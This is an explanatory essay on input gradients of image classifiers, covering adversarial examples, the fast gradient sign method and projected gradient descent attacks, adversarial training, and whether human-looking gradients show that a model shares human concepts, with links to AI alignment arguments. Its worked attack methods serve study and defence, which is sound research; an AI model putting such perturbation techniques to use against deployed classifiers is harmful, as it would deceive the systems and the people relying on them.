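# Do human-looking gradients show that a model's representations are aligned with ours?

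## Input gradients and the claims built on them

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". For any picture, one can calculate how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The result, called the input gradient, has one number for every number in the image, so people can display it as a picture too. For most classifiers, that picture looks like static. For some, it shows outlines and parts of the object in the photograph. Researchers have taken this resemblance as a sign that these classifiers are harder to fool, or even that they have learned the visual concepts people use, but evidence for one of these conclusions may not support the other.

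### A classifier with four pixels

Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A toy version has all the parts that matter here. Take a grey image of four pixels, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a classifier that computes two scores:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = 4a + 2b, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = 4c + 2d$$

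These raw scores are the logits. If *a* and *b* are 0.5 while *c* and *d* are 0.4, the logits are 3.0 for cat and 2.4 for dog. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Here the results before division are 20.1 and 11.0, so cat gets 65% and dog 35%. The loss measures how wrong this output is, given the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so if the picture shows a cat, the loss is about 0.44.

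Training adjusts the weights (here the 4s and 2s) to reduce the loss over many labelled pictures. The input gradient uses the same calculus, but keeps the weights fixed and measures how the loss changes with each pixel. In the toy case, the gradient is −1.42 for *a*, −0.71 for *b*, +1.42 for *c* and +0.71 for *d*. Brightening *a* improves the classifier's answer, and brightening *c* worsens it twice as fast as brightening *d* does.

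An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 can use those signs to choose the changes. Darkening *a* and *b* by 0.1 and brightening *c* and *d* by 0.1 swaps the two logits, so the output becomes "dog" at 65%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named this the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and explained why real images are far more vulnerable to it than four-pixel ones. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing every input by ε can shift the score by ε·*m*·*n*. In the four-pixel example that is 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2, which turns cat's lead of 0.6 into a lead of 0.6 for dog. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With weights of the same average size, the same shift would take a change of about 0.00013 per input, roughly a thirtieth of the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can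 store.

### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model's answer changes but a person's does not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported them in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, and for every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, whereas a far weaker change aimed at that classifier brought its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

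Such results made people doubt what the networks had learned. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village because they worked on natural images but failed on other inputs. One of their experiments shows that a model can be accurate on ordinary test images even when its gradient means nothing to a person. They trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which it did with 1.6% error. Its input gradient, drawn as a picture, had no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7, yet moving the images along the signs of that gradient raised the error to 99%.

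Studying the problem requires a limit on how much the attacker may change an image. Ideally the attacker could make any change that wouldn't alter the label a person gives the image, but nobody can define that set of changes rigorously, as Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* Researchers therefore measure the size of a change with a norm and set a limit on it, ε, called the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. All images within ε of the original make up the norm ball. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges that neither norm models human perception perfectly,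 but keeps them because each gives an explicit definition.

In a deep network one step along the gradient often misses the worst image in the ball, because the gradient itself changes as the image moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

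$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss, θ the weights, *y* the true label and α the step size. If a step carries the image outside the ball, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

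Adversarial training then puts the attack inside the training loop. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images, it minimises the loss on the worst version of each that the attack can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, with the loss averaged over the attacked versions of the labelled images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under their 20-step attack. The second figure, called robust accuracy, is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. Robust accuracy has risen since then, but slowly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category from a public leaderboard.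 The most robust of them reaches 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. It classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without such training.

### Three signs that people read as alignment

Adversarially trained networks have *perceptually aligned gradients*, a side effect that is not part of the training objective. Changing an image along such a network's input gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network adds what looks like noise. Ganz and colleagues describe the "prevailing hypothesis" as the view that these gradients show the network's features are closer to those of human vision. They also note that the property is qualitative. Researchers judge it by making large changes to images and looking at the results.

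A *saliency map* marks which pixels are said to matter for a model's output. The simplest kind shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel. Maps from robust networks tend to look cleaner and to follow the object. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) take this to suggest that more human-like representations of concepts go along with protection from attack.

Some classifiers also have *generative ability*. Repeatedly adjusting noise or an unrelated photograph along their gradient towards "dog" turns it into a recognisable dog, although nobody trained them to produce pictures. This can seem to show that they contain something like our idea of a dog. Some researchers predict a model's robustness from how its gradients look, a conjecture called the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis.

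### What the signs are supposed to show

People cite these signs for at least three claims, each stronger than the one before. *Local stability* is the claim that no change within the budget alters the model's label. *Shared sensitivity* says that whenever a change to an image does alter the model's label, it alters people's judgement too. The most ambitious claim is *shared concepts*: the model and people put the same images in the same categories, including strange images made specially to separate them. It helps to write *f* for the model's label and *O* for the label people would give. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call *O* the oracle, and they state the goal of robust classification as agreement with it even on rare and unnatural inputs. For images that people can label at all, the claims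 then read:

- Local stability: *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Shared sensitivity: if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), then *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*).
- Shared concepts: *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*).

Shared concepts imply shared sensitivity, because a label that always matches ours can change only when ours does. Shared sensitivity implies local stability if the ball is small enough that people's own label stays the same everywhere inside it. Neither implication is guaranteed to hold in reverse.

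*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest counterexample, a classifier that outputs "cat" for every image. No attack can change its label, so it is perfectly stable at any perturbation budget. It even satisfies shared sensitivity, though only trivially, because no change to the image affects its output. Yet it plainly has no concept of a cat. This has also happened in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks collapsed into predicting one fixed class.

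Accuracy and stability together are not enough, although requiring accuracy does rule out a constant classifier. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, consists almost entirely of pixels near 0 or near 1. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 before reading the digit. It can be accurate, and it is very stable, since changing a pixel by 0.3 rarely alters the rounding. But suppose someone adds strokes of brightness 0.4 to a handwritten 1, turning it into a 4. A person now reads a 4, but the rounding removes the new strokes, so the rest of the classifier receives the same image as before.

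Tramèr and colleagues showed the same failure in a trained network with a formal guarantee. Its makers had proved that it would keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of Tramèr's team altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, staying within that limit and trying to turn each into a different digit. In a study with 40 human judges, most judges agreed on a new label for 88% of the altered images. The network matched the human labels on 12% of the 50 images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's output would stay the same, and on these images the output should have changed.

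According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network can be this wrong and still score well on the test set because datasets contain features that are predictive and hard to disturb but are not what people mean by the category. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels has very little to do with what makes a digit an 8, yet it predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even with noise of 0.4 per pixel.

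The generous budget of 0.4 is partly to blame, but the problem remains at smaller budgets. In the same experiments, even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 agreed with people on the altered digits less often than an undefended network did. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that a strong attack had produced against its best network at the usual budget of 8/255. People agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like the labeled object. The study was small, but it suggests that the usual budget already allows some changes that alter the label people would give. A model that kept the original label after those changes would be wrong.

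None of this rules out a statistical link between robustness and agreement with people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that attacks succeed because the set of images a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to a person. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, as we would expect if robustness and agreement with people tend to improve together. But a tendency across networks does not guarantee that any single robust network agrees with people, which is also the conclusion of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

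### Why AI safety researchers care

Nobody can rely on a system to pursue something for which it has no concept. Rane and colleagues give the example of an image model that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Ask such a system to protect wolves and it would, at best, look after snow. An earlier paper by the same group, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), makes the argument formally for systems that infer people's aims from their behaviour: if the system ignores the concepts a person is using to understand a situation, it will make systematic mistakes about what that person values. Having the concept is not enough either, since a system might possess it and act on something else. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls it a necessary condition, and adds a reason to care about unnatural inputs in particular.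 A function that recognises good outcomes almost perfectly on ordinary cases becomes dangerous once a powerful search uses it as a target, because the search will turn up the extraordinary cases where the function is wrong. (Whether training can remove such cases altogether is a matter of dispute.)

Stanislav Fort, a machine learning researcher, built a research programme on this parallel in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024). People easily map images to meanings but cannot write down the function they use. Engineers convey it to a machine through labelled examples, and the machine's version matches on almost every image anyone would think to check. The mismatches are numerous but so rare that random testing never finds them, while a deliberate search finds one near almost any picture. Fort thinks human values are also implicit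 and conveyed by examples, and that machines are likely to learn them well on average but with failures that only an active search exposes. Vision is a more constrained problem with established benchmarks, so Fort argues that researchers should solve it first and will have to solve it on the way to alignment anyway.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he counted over nine thousand papers in ten years, described very limited progress, and advised the audience to choose problems that do not contain adversarial examples as a special case. The analogy between vision and alignment is also imperfect. In vision, the objective is simply to keep the original label, and an attack can test a new defence automatically.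 Carlini could think of no mathematical function that is 1 whenever a language model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and human values are even harder to specify.

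## How robust training changes what gradients look like

Robust networks got their reputation for human-like vision from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper mainly argues that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, but a later part shows the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers side by side, and the difference is easy to see.

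### The 2018 pictures

The team used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. On each dataset they trained ordinary networks and networks that resisted ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would notice. The team only rescaled the gradient values and clipped extreme ones, whereas earlier researchers had needed extra techniques to get anything readable out of an ordinary network's gradients.

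They then ran projected gradient descent starting from test images, mostly with perturbation budgets far larger than those used in training, so that the attack could make visible changes.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget in training | ℓ∞ budget for the pictures | ℓ2 budget in training | ℓ2 budget for the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
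| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

Attacking an ordinary network produced a grainy copy of the original image, while attacking a robust one produced an image with visible features of another class that could often pass for a member of that class. Tsipras and colleagues took this as some evidence that adversarial training does more than hide useful gradients from the attacker.

Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too must be closer to human vision. But alignment would also require the network to respond to changes people notice, and a network can fail to do that, as happened with the hand-altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory" and credited Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with a related result on digits and other characters. Ross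 and Doshi-Velez had penalised large input gradients during training, without using any attacks, and had also got gradients that made more sense to people.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An artificial task in the same 2018 paper illustrates one possible reason why training against tiny changes alters the gradient so much. Labels are +1 or −1, and the first input equals the label 95% of the time. Every other input is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted very slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these noisy inputs and the shift is 0.04. Each has the right sign only about 52% of the time, but their average has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on the average.

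An attacker who can move every input by 0.08 can reverse the shift, which makes the average almost always wrong. Training against this attacker makes the classifier rely on the first input, which is right less often but keeps its sign under any change smaller than 1. Since the classifier is linear, its input gradient is its list of weights. Robust training therefore concentrates the gradient on the first input instead of spreading it over thousands of noisy ones, as ordinary training does.

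Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs are like this. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

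$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training doesn't favor fur over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. Adversarial training does, because an attacker can change the invisible pattern to make the classifier predict the wrong label.

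To show that such patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took each training image, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. They changed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then gave it that label in the new training set, though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these altered images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

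The new network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet it got 87.9%. The small changes may have added faint traces of real cat features, and Gabriel Goh found in a published response that such leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this better by making the wrong label depend on the true class, so that, for example, all dogs were labeled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like would then mislabel dogs in the test set as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the network must have learned a good deal from patterns that people could not see in the images.

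The team also used a robust network to make new training images. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer responded as it had to the original. Ordinary training on these new images, with no attacks, produced a classifier with good accuracy on attacked images from the normal test set. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data.

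These experiments show that invisible predictive patterns exist and that networks can use them, but not that every adversarial example comes from one. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition.

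The 2019 paper also derives the change in gradients mathematically, for a simple case. Picture two clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, each with the same covariance Σ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The best classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. This can be far from the line joining the two centres, because the classifier gives extra weight to directions in which the clouds are thin. Robust training replaces Σ with

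$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. The added terms make the clouds rounder as far as the classifier is concerned. Take μ = (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient is then 44 degrees away from the line between the centres, and with λ = 1 the robust gradient is only 22 degrees away. Following the robust gradient therefore leads more directly from one class towards the other. If real images behave similarly, that would help to explain why attacks on robust networks produce recognisable animals.

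If, as this account holds, an ordinary network relies on patterns people can't see, an explanation of its decisions that makes sense to people will leave some of those patterns out. Ilyas and colleagues say that methods that make explanations look tidier hide what the model uses. The noisy gradient may show what the network uses more accurately than a tidier explanation does.

### The same look without adversarial training

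All this could still have been a quirk of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested that with randomised smoothing, a defence that needs no attacks during training. It takes a network *f*, adds random noise to many copies of an image, and averages the network's outputs on them:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

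The noise level σ sets how far the copies stray from the original. Since a small change to the image barely alters the collection of noisy copies, it can barely alter their average, whatever the network does on any single copy. This yields a guarantee. If the averaged probabilities of the top two classes are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the label cannot change under any δ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

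where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.05, the safe distance is about 0.73. In practice nobody can compute the average exactly, so one estimates it from a sample of copies, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

Kaur and colleagues took an ImageNet network trained on noisy but not adversarial images and smoothed it with σ = 0.5. They then changed images over 300 gradient steps towards a chosen class, averaging over 20 noisy copies at each step and limiting the total ℓ2 change to 40. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit allows a typical change of about 26 out of 255 in each colour value, which is easy to see. The resulting images resembled the chosen class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network. The same procedure on an ordinary network only added grain.

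Averaging over copies explains little of this, because using a single copy per step gave pictures that were only slightly less developed. One terrier, for example, had fewer ears. The noise level made more difference. The procedure tended to paint one coherent object at σ = 1, but scattered pieces of the object around the image at σ = 0.25. On the same smoothed network, raising the target's logit gave more convincing pictures than lowering the cross-entropy loss, so how human a network's gradients look depends partly on which objective the researcher differentiates.

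### How much robustness the look requires

*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) gives a good reason not to use human-looking gradients to judge how robust a network is, even though two quite different defences produce them. The team adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured their accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

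| Budget in training | Clean images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the objects in the images, even for the network trained at 1/255. A much larger attack on these networks, with a budget of 32/255, often made images resemble another class, turning cats into dogs, frogs into deer and trucks into cars. Yet at the usual test budget of 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 has less than a tenth of the robust accuracy of the one trained at 8/255. These accuracies were measured with ten steps of PGD, a fairly weak attack, so the true values are probably lower.

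The network trained at 1/255 keeps a third of its accuracy at 4/255, where the ordinary network keeps almost none. So human-looking gradients may still require some robustness. But we can't judge how robust a network is from how its gradients look, because most of the visible change has already happened at a training budget of 1/255.

Kaur and colleagues had found something similar when they compared their smoothed network with one that also used adversarial training. The second network had much better guaranteed accuracy, but they saw no large difference in the quality of the pictures.

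Both comparisons rely on people looking at a few examples, and a finer measure might pick up differences that the eye misses. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) measured how similar each network's gradients were to the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable, which they estimated with an image generator. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. Such a measure is no better than looking at examples for judging robustness, because two networks on opposite sides of the peak can have the same similarity even when one is much more robust.

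Training with small perturbations also brings some practical benefits. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. The ordinary network got 54.0% right, and the one trained with perturbations of up to 1/255 got 76.0%. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% at 4/255 and fell to 69.3% at 8/255. A network that is only slightly robust may therefore be better for learning features that carry over to new images.

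### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a mathematical reason why robustness and readable gradients go together. They measured robustness at an image *x* by ρ(*x*), the ℓ2 length of the smallest change that alters the label. This is the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one answer to another. Their measure of alignment compares the image with the gradient of the winning logit Ψ:

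$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

The numerator multiplies image and gradient pixel by pixel and adds up the results, so α is large when the gradient resembles the image or its negative.

For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score, with no constant term, ρ and α are the same number. The four-pixel classifier with logits 4*a* + 2*b* and 4*c* + 2*d* shows why. Its score is the difference between the logits, which has weights (4, 2, −4, −2). For the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), the score is 0.6. The weights have length 6.32, so the boundary is 0.6 / 6.32 = 0.095 away, and the angle between image and weights is 84 degrees. If *c* and *d* are made black, the image becomes more like the weights. The angle shrinks to 48 degrees and the distance to the boundary grows to 0.47, so an attacker has to change the image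 five times as much.

Most image networks are linear only in patches. Within each patch a logit is a linear function plus a constant that comes from the network's bias terms. Write *g* for the gradient of the gap between the winning logit and its nearest rival, and β for the constant part of that gap. Etmann and colleagues show that the distance to the boundary, as estimated from the local patch, satisfies

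$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

The first term is the alignment. The second doesn't depend on whether the gradient resembles the image, so where the constant is large, an image can be far from the boundary even if its gradient looks nothing like the image. The estimate also assumes that the patch reaches the boundary. It usually doesn't, but in the paper's experiments the estimate still closely followed the distances found by real attacks.

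They tested the link on 16 MNIST networks and on an ImageNet network that they fine-tuned with a penalty on gradient size, set at seven different strengths. On both datasets, networks with higher median robustness had higher median alignment, though on MNIST the rise eventually levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, images with better-aligned gradients were also farther from the decision boundary. Within the ImageNet networks, there was no visible correlation between an image's gradient alignment and its distance from the boundary.

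The averages could still rise because α uses absolute values, which discard the sign. On ImageNet the products of image and gradient were centred near zero, so a gradient was about as likely to be a faint negative of the photograph as a faint copy. The median α therefore measures how widely the products scatter. Etmann and colleagues attribute the weak link to the strong nonlinearity that a task as hard as ImageNet requires. Consistent with this, stronger penalties made the ImageNet networks more linear, and the alignment term's share of the bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. On MNIST the linear part of the logit gap shrank sharply once robustness passed a certain point, roughly where alignment stopped rising.

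Etmann and colleagues warn against equating α with interpretability. The measure is highest when the gradient is an exact copy of the photograph, including the background, whatever the class. The black background of an MNIST digit adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, so a network's sensitivity to a missing stroke does not raise α. The measure also depends on how the image encodes colour.

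Researchers nonetheless used the result as a test of robustness. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) cites it and presents cleaner saliency maps as further evidence that a new training method is robust. The medians slightly support that argument, but the networks that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 1/255 would have passed the same visual test.

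### One name for several observations

Kaur and colleagues coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients" in 2019. They meant that following the gradient for many steps produces a picture of the target class, a process Santurkar and colleagues had used to generate images with a robust classifier. Ganz and colleagues meant that the gradient at a given image highlights the parts people find relevant. Srinivas and colleagues distinguished these two meanings from a third observation, that averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, a method called SmoothGrad, gives sharper pictures than a plain gradient does. They used the term for all three because each involves the gradients of a robust model.

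The three need not occur together. SmoothGrad can produce a readable map from an undefended network, because its averaging amounts to taking the gradient of a smoothed version of that network. The map describes the smoothed version, but an attacker still faces the original. Producing a picture over hundreds of steps also differs from highlighting the right pixels in one step, because the steps lead through images far from any photograph the network was trained on. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a claim that a model "has perceptually aligned gradients" unless they know which of the three its makers checked.

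Tsipras, Kaur, Aggarwal and their colleagues all judged the gradients by eye. That is convincing for comparing an ordinary network with a robust one, because the difference is large. Differences among robust networks are subtler, so a handful of pictures is weak evidence of them.

### Robust gradients as tools in 2026

Robust networks' gradients remain useful in practice. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to show what would have to change in a photograph for an ordinary classifier to give a different answer. A search for the smallest such change tends to find an adversarial example, which changes the answer without explaining it. Citing the work on perceptually aligned gradients, they instead measured the distance between images through the internal layers of a separate, robust network. This measure uses the derivatives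 of those layers with respect to the pixels, rather than the gradient of a class score.

Morphing one image into another using distances from an ordinary network produced intermediate images that faded and jumped between classes. With the robust network, the changes were smooth. On animal photographs, the full method scored 8.3 on FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, against 12.7 for the best competing method. The gap was much wider, 9.1 against 28.3, on a version of FID computed with a robust network, though that measure may be biased towards methods built on robust features. The full method also differs from its competitors in other ways, such as starting its search from a real image of the target class, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the robust network.

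*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) used such gradients to improve an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. The researchers ran the generator backwards from real photographs and trained a classifier to distinguish the half-finished images on those paths from the ones produced by running it forwards. The classifier's gradient then nudged new images towards the paths that end in real photographs. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and extra nudges helped only erratically. With adversarial training, the best FID on CIFAR-10 was 3.47, compared with 4.34 for the uncorrected generator. A network trained to estimate the score directly, without a classifier, did slightly better, at 3.37.

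## Why human-looking gradients arise

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the input gradient of the loss, but many saliency maps show that of a single class's logit. The difference matters because a network's logit gradients can change to look like almost anything while its predictions stay the same.

### One classifier, many gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a simple property of softmax. Suppose someone adds the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit. Each exponential grows by the factor *e* to the power *g*(*x*), and so does their total, so the factor cancels:

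$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The network's class probabilities stay the same for every image, as do its accuracy and robustness, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇*g*.

Suppose a classifier takes images with two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and has logits *f*₁ = *x*₁ and *f*₂ = −*x*₁. Only the first pixel affects its predictions, and the gradient of *f*₁ is (1, 0). Adding 10*x*₂ to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, but it changes the gradient of the first logit to (1, 10). A saliency map made from this gradient would mark the second pixel as ten times as important as the first, although the second pixel still has no effect on any prediction.

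Adding the same *g*(*x*) to every logit can also make the gradients look very human. If *g*(*x*) is half the squared length of the image times a large constant *c*, then ∇*g* is *c* times the image, and every logit gradient looks like the image itself. The alignment measure α of Etmann and colleagues, which uses the gradient of the winning logit, would then be close to its maximum, even though the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

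Adversarial training does not rule this out, because its attacks work through the loss, and the logit shift doesn't change the loss on any image, attacked or not. Bojan and colleagues cite the logit-shift result as a reason to guide image generators with robust classifiers, whose gradients they describe as resistant to arbitrary manipulation, but that isn't true of the gradients of single logits.

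The loss gradient does not change under the shift either. For true class *i* it is

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

The shift subtracts ∇*g* once and then adds it back in portions that sum to one, so the loss gradient doesn't change. In the two-pixel case, the loss gradient for class 1 is (−2*p*₂, 0) both before and after the shift.

Srinivas and Fleuret show another reason that loss gradients are unreliable. Adding a sine wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative for a pixel by 10. They also point out that the loss gradient is close to zero wherever the network is confident and correct, so noise left over from training can easily dominate it.

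Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) proved in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* that a classifier can have the wrong gradients even when its probabilities are very close to the true ones. In their simulation, an input has 50 numbers, and the true probability of one of two labels depends smoothly on the first. They added ripples to the true probabilities to get the classifier's probabilities, then made the ripples closer together and shallower. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones, fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343. When the ripples got shallower more slowly, the divergence still fell tenfold, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

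Sahu and colleagues also proved a positive result for the noisy images inside a diffusion model, which turns noise into pictures step by step. If the classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities, a divergence of ε² between the two limits the gradient error to roughly *d*ε, where *d* is the number of inputs. Halving this limit therefore requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. They warn that typical deep networks may not meet all of the smoothness conditions. Still, the result suggests that robust training could help in a way that accuracy does not, by penalising ripples in the classifier's output.

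### Logits as a hidden model of images

Since predictions constrain logit gradients so little, it is odd that real networks' logit gradients have any structure at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an unintended model of what images look like. Raise *e* to the power of each logit and divide by a constant *Z*, chosen so that the total over all images and classes is 1:

$$p(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

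This is a joint probability density for images and labels. Working out the probability of each label given the image returns the softmax formula, so the density agrees with everything the classifier predicts. If there are *C* equally common classes, the log-density of images within class *i* is *f*ᵢ(*x*) − log *Z* + log *C*. The last two terms do not depend on the pixels, so they vanish when one takes the gradient:

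$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i) = \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

The left-hand side is a score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The logit gradient is therefore the score of the network's implicit density. Ordinary training fits only the label probabilities and never compares this density with real images, which leaves the function *g* free (joint energy-based models use the same formula but also train the density). In the two-pixel example, adding 10*x*₂ makes images with a bright second pixel far more probable without changing how the classifier labels them.

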